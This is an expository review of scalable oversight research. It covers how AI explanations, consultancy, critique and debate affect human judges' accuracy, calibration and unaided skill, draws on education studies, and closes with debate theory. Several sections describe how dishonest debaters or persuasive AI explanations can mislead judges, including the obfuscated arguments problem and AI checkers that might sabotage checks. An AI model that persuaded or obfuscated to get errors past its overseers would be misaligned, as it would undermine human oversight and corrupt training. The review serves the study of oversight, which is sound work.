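# Do AI explanations make human judges better at overseeing AI?

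## What human judges are asked to do, and how their competence is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker judge can supervise a more knowledgeable or capable AI system. The judge is usually a person, or a weaker AI model that stands in for one. The problem matters because developers train language models partly by having people compare or grade answers, which makes the approved kind of answer more frequent. When people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, the same training favours whatever looks good to them. A common proposal is to show judges AI-generated explanations, hints, critiques or debates. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because they measure different things.

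### Why people judge answers they could not have produced

On many tasks, human judges start out much less accurate than the AI system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same questions about specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. The people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, while the model was right 68.9% of the time.

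*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to keep people involved despite this gap, rather than leave the checking to a second AI. People may still catch errors that AI checkers miss. They are also the authority on what people want, particularly in new situations. And an AI checker may be untrustworthy and could even sabotage the check.

Their own experiment, on the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, supports the first reason, complementary skill. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, but on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were about eleven percentage points more accurate. Xu and colleagues found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of their questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify which ones. The argument from complementary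 skill therefore depends heavily on the task, whereas the arguments from values and from trust would hold even if AI checkers were more accurate than people on every question with a known answer.

### From direct judging to debate

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that sets what the judge sees, whom the judge may question and what verdict the judge must give. A question from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate the main protocols. It concerns Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar built on formal logic, which very few people can read. The judge sees the English sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" and must pick the better of two Lojban translations. The translations differ only in one word, which is *klaku* in translation A and *krixa* in translation B.

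In direct judging, the judge picks A or B with no help. This is the natural baseline, and non-experts score close to chance. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants answering questions on Lojban, medicine and law got 55% right at this stage. When a question concerns a text, researchers can add a second baseline by letting the judge read the whole text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both baselines to measure how much of the gap between an uninformed and an informed judge a protocol closed.

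In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer that the experimenters assign to it, and this answer is usually wrong half the time. If the choice is between *klaku* and *krixa*, the AI is assigned one of them effectively at random. The judge may ask what each word means, but the AI is still arguing for its assigned answer when it replies.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", so A must be right. The judge is in much the same position as someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer, a comparison that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also makes. The term originally applied only when developers also trained the AI to be as convincing as possible. Most experiments omit this training, so their judges face a milder opponent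 than the original idea called for.

In critique, a second AI examines the first one's answer. In the Lojban case, the critic might object that the gloss of *krixa* is wrong, or might agree that A is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic do either, and the judge then decides whether the proposed answer is correct. The judges in this study were AI models, and rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

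In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. One debater defends *klaku* and the other *krixa*. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write at the same time, for three turns of up to 100 words each. Kenton and colleagues also studied "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer the AI would have given anyway. This lets researchers see how often the judge follows the AI's preferred answer when that answer is wrong.

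A good experiment needs judges who do not know the answer and a record of what they believed beforehand, so that researchers can separate what the judges already knew from what the aid added. Some researchers hide a text from the judge and show it only to the AI. Carro and colleagues instead chose obscure scientific and technological developments. Their human judges chose between two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again. They scored 48.5% before the debate. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, judges set a probability slider before seeing the AI's answer, again after reading it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of AI-written research hints, such as looking up the exact meaning of *klaku*.

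### Four things an aid can change

Assisted accuracy is the share of verdicts that judges get right while the aid is available. Most studies report this measure first, and it is the easiest one to misread.

A judge's detection rate is the share of the AI's mistakes that the judge rejects. The opposite of detection is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. A low detection rate alone does not prove that the aid misled anyone, because questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Jain and colleagues therefore compare assisted and unassisted judges on the same AI mistakes, and use the term overreliance only when the aid makes judges worse than they would be without it.

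Calibration is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated judge is 90% confident in choosing translation A, and equally confident in many other verdicts, about nine in ten of those verdicts should be correct. Calibration is useful because judges can pass cases they are unsure about to an expert, but nobody is alerted when a judge is confidently wrong.

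Unaided competence is the ability to judge new cases correctly after the aid is removed. An experiment can measure it only by ending with a test on new questions without AI, such as a new pair of Lojban sentences.

These outcomes differ because an explanation both informs and persuades. The judge can look up the claim that *krixa* means "scream", but the claim also gives the judge a reason to stop looking. Information and persuasion both lead the judge toward the truth when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, persuasion leads the judge away from the truth, possibly by more than the information can offset. The fact-checking data of Jain and colleagues fit this account. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right 84 to 86% of the time on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. They did significantly worse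 than unassisted raters on sentences that the AI had misjudged, and the overall gain was not significant. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not significant.

Calibration can also worsen as error detection improves. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed half the judges AI-written arguments for both answers before the judges questioned the AI. In an exploratory analysis, these judges were more accurate than the others on questions the AI got wrong. But on average, their probabilities were further from the truth than those of the other judges, who trusted the AI more. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so judges could give good probabilities by trusting it, even if they couldn't spot its errors. Telling a judge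 what *klaku* means may help them reach the right verdict on this sentence without improving their unaided competence on the next.

### The arithmetic of assisted accuracy

A short formula makes the relation between the first two outcomes exact. Let *p* be how often the AI is right, *a* the judge's accuracy when the AI is right, and *b* the judge's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Then

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

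With two possible answers, *b* is the rate at which the judge catches the AI's mistakes. With more than two, the judge must also find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. In the most successful condition tested by Jain and colleagues, raters saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered, without its reasoning or verdict. On the low-confidence sentences, *p* was 0.605, *a* was 0.793 and *b* was 0.640, and the formula gives 73.3%, matching the figure they reported.

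A judge who always agrees with the AI has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and therefore scores *p*. This simple deference is hard to beat. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and a judge has *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.40. Compared with deferring, the judge gains 10 points by catching mistakes (0.25 × 0.40) and loses 11.25 points by rejecting good answers (0.75 × 0.15), for a score of 73.75%. If *p* rises to 0.95 while *a* and *b* stay the same, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the loss grows to 14.25, so the judge scores about 83%. This judge beats deference only when the AI is right less than about 73% of the time.

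In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, human judges scored lower than the AI alone. The AI scored 75%, judges who questioned it freely scored 69%, and those who had first read arguments for both sides scored 73%.

Beating deference does not prove good judgment either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same work, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outscored both the AI and people working alone. On the experiment's factual-knowledge questions, people who had talked less with the AI were more often right. That pattern would arise if people answered when they knew the answer and deferred when they did not. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 20% of questions, spread evenly over the AI's successes and failures, and defers on the rest. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.20, and with *p* = 0.75 the pair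 scores 80% without the judge evaluating any arguments. This advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the judge knows.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give the extreme example of an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that OpenTrust, though it involves no oversight, would beat any real protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong AI, because current models mostly give true answers.

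### How an aid can raise accuracy and let more errors through

If a persuasive explanation raises *a* by 10 points and lowers *b* by 10 points for the judge with *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.40, accuracy changes by 10·*p* − 10·(1 − *p*) = 10·(2*p* − 1) points. The explanation has the same effect on the judge in every row below, and only the AI's reliability differs.

| AI is right (*p*) | Always agreeing | Judge without aid | Judge with aid | Change in points |
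|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 73.75% | 78.75% | +5 |
| 90% | 90% | 80.5% | 88.5% | +8 |
| 95% | 95% | 82.75% | 91.75% | +9 |

The aid would look useless in an experiment at *p* = 0.5 and successful in one at *p* = 0.9, but in both, the judge catches 30% of the AI's mistakes with the aid, down from 40% without it. At *p* = 0.75, the aid lets the judge outperform deference to the AI, even though the judge misses more errors.

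Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the formula leaves out. Elasky and colleagues point out that, in training, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They also avoid plain accuracy as their main score, because a judge can do well on it by defaulting to one verdict.

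Signal detection theory can describe such shifts by separating sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, the amount of doubt an overseer needs before rejecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI overseers. Error detection stayed near 100% when the overseers saw longer accounts of how an answer was reached, but the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%. The longer accounts made that overseer readier to reject answers without improving its ability to tell flawed ones from sound ones.

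No single summary number is enough to judge an aid, though. The judge in the table rejects wrong answers 25 percentage points more often than right ones, both before and after the aid. The standard sensitivity measure, *d′*, rises from 0.78 to 1.12 because it gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a third measure, the logarithm of the judge's belief in an AI that argues for the truth minus the logarithm of the belief in one that argues for a falsehood. With the judge's acceptance rates in place of beliefs, it falls from 0.35 to 0.31. The same aid thus looks neutral, helpful or harmful depending on the measure, and readers need *a* and *b* themselves to tell what happened.

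### Why assigning the wrong answer half the time penalises deference

In ordinary consultancy, the AI is assigned to argue for the correct answer half the time, so *p* is 0.5 by design. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, however reliable the AI would have been if it had chosen its own side. In open consultancy, the AI does choose its side, so the same judge would score 90% with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

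The even split gives researchers as many cases with a wrong AI as with a right one, so they can measure *a* and *b* equally well. Kenton and colleagues add that it imitates a worst case for training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But they concede that it makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. A harder test is whether a protocol beats open consultancy, where judges can do well by deferring to the AI.

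One cannot convert results from one design to the other just by changing *p* in the formula, because *b* may change too. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer themselves than against consultants who were assigned one. Their explanation is that the questions a strong AI gets wrong are harder than average, whereas assigning answers by coin toss produces wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If that is right, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well judges would catch the mistakes an AI makes on its own.

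## Teaching experiments: when worked solutions help and when struggle helps

Education researchers have studied for decades how well people perform without help, because lessons are usually tested by an exam that students sit unaided. In some experiments students learn more when a teacher shows them a complete solution, and in others they learn more when they first try to find one and fail. These results differ mostly because the students differed in what they already knew and in whether they received a correct explanation afterwards. People who judge AI systems can rarely count on receiving such an explanation.

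These researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average student in the better group outscored about 69% of the other group.

### Why novices learn from solved problems

A worked example is a problem shown with its step-by-step solution. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students could do better by studying solved problems than by spending the time solving problems themselves. Researchers call this the worked-example effect. The usual explanation, which Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) give in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, is based on the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what a person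 is thinking about at the moment.

A novice solving (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a* must remember the goal, compare the current equation with it and try possible moves, many of which lead nowhere. This search leaves little attention for noticing the general pattern, which is to undo the operations in reverse order. A worked example shows the steps, multiplying by *c* and then subtracting *b*, so the student can concentrate on why they come in that order. A meta-analysis that pooled 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics found an average benefit of 0.48 (effect size).

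But reading the steps is not enough. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that the students who learned most from examples explained the steps to themselves. Hahn and colleagues say that a productive self-explanation in physics identifies the relevant principle, why it applies, and what each mathematical operation is for. Chi's students decided how much to explain, so the stronger students may simply have explained more. Experiments in which a teacher or computer prompts only some students to explain avoid this problem.

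Those experiments found benefits on average, but the size of the benefit varied. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a review for teachers, summarizes results from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Prompts to self-explain had an effect of 0.79 when students were studying a text, 0.48 when they were solving problems and 0.36 when they were studying worked examples. Prompts that asked students to justify something had an effect of 0.42, compared with 0.87 for prompts that asked them to work out a concept.

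*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains from self-explanation prompts on tests taken straight after the lesson, but much less evidence of gains in ordinary classrooms or after a delay. According to The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, the meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics found a smaller benefit when the examples came with self-explanation prompts. Such comparisons are mostly between different studies, so the prompts may not be the cause. Still, a prompt such as "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?" can only help students who can work out an answer, and it may add to the load on working memory for those who can't.

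### When the same guidance stops helping

Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that a technique for reducing the load on beginners' working memory may stop helping, or even do harm, once they know enough. Researchers call this expertise reversal. A student who already knows how to rearrange equations, for example, has to read through the familiar steps of a worked solution and match them to a method that already works. Teachers can respond by "fading" their examples, which means removing more of the solution as the student improves.

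The evidence for expertise reversal is broad. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and almost 6,000 learners. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment that came close to randomly assigning expertise. The researchers gave some of the 93 students an introduction to statistics with extra examples and illustrations, making them relative experts. Everyone then learned from a computer program, either with or without explanations. The reversal appeared on a test of transfer, which asks students to apply what they learned to new problems, but not on a test of retention.

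That difference matters for oversight because each case may be new. An aid could look harmless if researchers tested only whether judges remembered the information it provided.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Productive failure reverses the usual order of a lesson. Students try a problem they cannot yet solve before the teacher explains the method. For example, a class that knows how to calculate an average might try to invent a measure of how consistent a basketball player's scores are before learning about the standard deviation. Most attempts will fall short, but the students will have recalled what they know and found where it fails, so they have a reason to care about each part of the formula when the teacher presents it.

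Manu Kapur introduced the idea in 2008. The usual comparison group receives instruction first and then works on problems. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur for an average benefit of about 0.36 standard deviations, and about 0.58 when lessons followed the design closely. By the bell-curve conversion, the average student who struggled first outscored about 64% of those who received instruction first, or about 72% under the closer design.

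Memory research supports the same conclusion. In a typical experiment, some people read the word pair "hot–cold" while others see "hot–c___" and fill in the missing word. People tend to remember words they produced better than words they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) reviews this research and notes that people also learn from failed attempts when the answer or instruction follows, though not always as much as from successful ones. But recalling a word is very different from judging an argument, so productive failure is the more relevant finding for oversight.

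### How both findings can be true

Experiments on worked examples and on productive failure test different things. Worked-example experiments usually compare studying a solution with solving problems alone, so some of the students who struggle may never see a good method. In productive-failure experiments, every student sees a good method, either before or after trying the problems. A benefit from struggling first therefore doesn't show that struggle can replace instruction.

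Brcic and Frljic combine struggle and worked solutions in a lesson plan. The student tries a hard problem, the teacher asks guiding questions, and then the student sees a worked example. The student then practices on a varied second problem and takes a test without help. Brcic and Frljic based the plan on separate findings, not on an experiment on the whole sequence, but it is consistent with both sets of results.

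How useful a first attempt is depends on what the person already knows. The students who try to measure a player's consistency already know about averages and differences, which gives them something to try. A judge who has never seen Lojban can only guess between *klaku* and *krixa*, and probably needs an explanation first. A judge who knows some Lojban would probably learn more by translating the sentence alone and then comparing the result with the AI's version than by reading the AI's full explanation at the start.

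### What happens when students can ask an AI for the answer

A chatbot can give students a full solution when they would otherwise have to struggle. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), a working paper later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested the consequences with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or a laptop. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

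The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only its textbook and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

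Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 points and GPT Tutor raised them by 36. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than those without AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, despite its much larger gain in practice.

When the researchers tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Two patterns suggest that students who used it did badly on the exam because they had copied its answers, rather than because it had taught them false methods. First, they did worse in practice on problems where GPT Base often reasoned incorrectly, but the researchers found no evidence that these errors carried over to the matching exam problems. Second, its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning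 errors, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Copying a wrong answer is overreliance, so the habit that lowered these students' exam scores also led them to accept the chatbot's mistakes.

Students who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: it had the right solution, and it withheld that solution from students. The trial cannot fully separate the effects of these differences, but the signs of copying suggest that withholding the solution did more to protect learning.

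A similar loss can appear within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with help from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the correct solutions in its instructions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

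Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions. They used scores on the first 12 problems, so weak participants with an AI could still get answers right and stay in the sample. The second trial therefore tested participants before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

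Liu and colleagues also counted how often participants skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up. After losing the AI, people skipped more often in the first trial (20% against 11%) and in the reading trial (8% against 1%). The difference in the second trial was not significant. In the second and third trials, the researchers gave the comparison groups a sidebar of their own and removed it at the same point, to rule out annoyance at a changed screen as the cause.

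How people used the AI seems to matter, but this evidence is weaker. In the second trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. These groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. People who had access to the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although both had worked without help. Differences between the people themselves must therefore explain some of this pattern.

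*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a programming trial that comes closer to oversight, because programmers increasingly have to check AI-written code. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In early pilots, a quarter or more of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

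The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of 0.74, and was not significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense because the programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them alone. If the pattern holds up, AI help most harms the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

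Some programmers learned a good deal while using the assistant, and screen recordings showed how they used it. Four people who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and resolved their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The more successful habits may be good ones, but the groups were small and participants again chose how to work, so these results don't prove that the habits caused the learning.

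The table puts the three sets of trials on a common scale. For the school trial, the figures are the estimated differences divided by the spread of scores among students without AI.

| Trial | Help during practice | Effect on later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Open chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Tutor that gave hints | −0.01 (not significant) |
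| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | Chatbot that gave answers | −0.45 (possibly inflated) |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | Chatbot that gave answers | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Chatbot that gave answers | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Chatbot that could write the code | −0.74 |

The effect has the same direction across three subjects, but its sizes are not strictly comparable because the tests and participants differed. None of these trials shows how long the loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a single session and say they do not know whether the effect would persist for hours or days.

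### Help that leaves the learner something to do

AI help does not always reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people studying algebra or statistics to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints, but the gains of the ChatGPT and tutor groups did not differ significantly. Brcic and Frljic also cite a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class built around active exercises.

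The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that AI tutors designed to withhold answers have not consistently beaten learning without AI. Choosing good practice problems may help more than improving the explanations. The Mack Institute interview *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a trial in which every student had the same AI tutor but only some received a personalised sequence of questions. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

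Researchers who compare a chatbot with a textbook also risk crediting the AI with the benefits of a good worked example. Hahn and colleagues avoided this in a university course on electricity and magnetism. They gave 86 students the same problem on Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge that produces it. Some students had the lecture script, some had a written worked example with questions that prompted them to explain it to themselves, and some had a chatbot that presented the same worked example and discussed their answers.

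Scores on a test of concepts rose from 58% to 74% with the chatbot, from 66% to 72% with the written example and from 59% to 67% with the script. The differences between these gains were not significant (*p* = 0.07), but with only three class groups in each condition, the trial was too small to rule out a real advantage for the chatbot. When 57 of the students retook the test four weeks later, the written-example group scored 81%, significantly more than the script group's 65%, and the chatbot group scored 72%. Some of the written-example group's lead probably came from initial differences between the groups and from which students returned. Still, conversation with an AI added no clear benefit to a worked example that already asked students to think.

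None of these trials asked students to find faults in a solution, which is what a judge has to do. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked this of some of the 155 computer science students they studied, who were learning to write proofs in formal logic. No AI wrote the material. All the students solved some proofs themselves. Between these proofs, one group watched complete worked examples, a second filled in the missing steps of "guided" examples with hints, and a third corrected "buggy" examples, in which an experienced instructor had changed a logical symbol or a rule name. The software did not mark the errors, but it told students at once whether each correction was right.

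On the final problems, which students solved without hints, the guided and buggy groups both averaged about 72 out of 100, compared with 68 for the group that had watched complete examples. The score combined accuracy, speed and the length of the proof. Students spent longer on the more active examples during training, so extra practice may explain part of the gain, although total time in the software was similar for all groups.

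The effects depended on students' prior knowledge, which the averages don't show. Among students with low starting scores, those who had used guided examples later applied 79% of rules correctly, compared with 72% for those who had watched examples, while buggy examples did not help significantly. Among students with high starting scores, buggy examples raised accuracy from 74% to 83% and cut the average time per problem from 11.2 to 6.3 minutes, while guided examples did not significantly improve accuracy. Tithi and colleagues ran many such comparisons and corrected for only some of them, so the exact figures need confirmation, but expertise reversal would predict this pattern.

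It does conflict with one suggestion from research on worked examples. The Learning Scientists report that correct examples beat incorrect ones on average in mathematics, but speculate that incorrect ones may be especially useful to students with little knowledge, who are most likely to make the mistakes shown. A possible reason is that students in the logic course had to find the errors themselves, and someone who cannot tell which step is wrong learns little from knowing that there is an error.

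### How a lesson differs from an oversight task

In most of these experiments, someone had made sure that the solution was correct. Teachers wrote the solutions in GPT Tutor's instructions, an instructor designed the physics chatbot's solution, and Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the answers. Nobody can do this for an overseer whose job is to find out whether the AI's answer is right. The students with GPT Base were closer to the overseer's position because their chatbot had not been given solutions and was wrong about half the time, and many of them copied its answers.

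Students also find out when they have made a mistake. Liu and colleagues showed the correct solution after every wrong answer, the logic software checked every correction, and a programmer can run the code and see it fail. An overseer who approves a flawed medical or legal argument may never find out, and could approve others like it with growing confidence. Trattner's theory of how people learn by checking an AI's verdicts assumes that a correct, independent explanation follows every claim. Productive failure also depends on such an explanation. Judges who form their own view before reading the AI's explanation make the useful first attempt, but if that explanation is wrong, the lesson that follows is false.

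The explanations also differ in purpose. A teacher chooses an example to make the reasoning clear, whereas an AI consultant, or a model trained on human approval, may write to persuade the judge. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) observes that a correct step-by-step explanation helps people learn, while an incorrect one makes its error persuasive.

Novices gain the most from a correct explanation and are the least able to recognise a wrong one. Detailed explanations are therefore good teaching for them if the AI is reliable, but could be the worst choice if it is not. Osano proposes that people learn to do a kind of work themselves before delegating it to an AI, and delegate only as far as they can independently verify the result. But this would rule out many of the cases for which researchers want scalable oversight, where the judge could not have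 produced the answer. Osano also leaves open whether people must learn to do a kind of work before they can check it.

Overseers need enough skill to notice when an AI aid has failed, even if they have it every day, because a chatbot will attempt almost any task and gives no reliable sign when a task is beyond its ability. Most adults get by without long division, which might suggest that overseers who always have an aid don't need unaided competence either. Osano replies that calculators are reliable at what they do and cannot attempt anything else, so students still had to learn the rest of mathematics for themselves.

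Teachers' methods could still be useful for training overseers on cases with known answers. A trainee could judge each case alone, then read a correct explanation, and move from guided examples to unmarked errors as their knowledge grew. This would give trainees the correct solutions and feedback that ordinary oversight lacks. But practice on planted errors may not prepare them for the mistakes an AI makes by itself. A changed symbol in a short proof may be much easier to catch than those mistakes, just as assigned wrong answers were easier to catch for the AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' study.

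## Theoretical models of checking, learning and persuasion

A judge who could not have produced an AI's answer may still be able to check parts of it. Theorists have tried to work out what such partial checks can achieve. Their models of debate and interactive proof address whether the judge reaches the right verdict, while Verification Learning Theory addresses whether the judge gets better at judging.

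### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A human judge decides which debater receives the reward, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is a debater's best strategy, and training should lead both debaters towards it. Irving and his colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds for human judges.

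The main reason to think debate helps human judges is that it can reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long, complicated change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

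A debate can quickly narrow a large question to a small one, as an example about counting primes shows. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice, the first debater, says there are 78,500. She must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and Bob, the second debater, points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

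Irving and colleagues generalised this argument by replacing the human judge with a computer program that can do only fairly quick calculations. With perfect debaters, this judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers it can work out quickly or, if an AI supplied a solution, check quickly.

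The theory predicts that a novice will judge correctly whenever the dispute ends in something the novice can check. A judge who knows no Lojban could decide between *klaku* and *krixa* if the debaters ended up disagreeing only about what a trusted dictionary says. But the judge must also follow the unusual rule that a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points. Irving and his co-authors worried that a judge might see Alice expose one of Bob's points as misleading and still believe Bob because another of his points was moving.

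### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can count the primes in each half himself. The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so they could always do this. Real debaters cannot always do this, and a dishonest debater can exploit that limit. Alice can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that Bob cannot tell which one is false, even though he knows her conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments.

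The judge cannot solve the problem by believing Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a far more powerful dishonest opponent. The drawback is that Alice has to write much more. In the programming example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

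Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the argument short by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In this protocol, Alice has to locate an error, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one.

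Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true and Bob suspects that one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can give each a probability of 90%, and Alice cannot identify a subclaim for which that is unreasonable. Yet ten such subclaims support her conclusion only weakly. If they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%.

The same tactic can defeat an honest argument. If Alice's ten subclaims are all true but hard to confirm, Bob can still lower the estimated probability of each one slightly. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. A program backed by many overlapping tests can meet this condition, because doubt about any one test matters little. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen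 and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected.

### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

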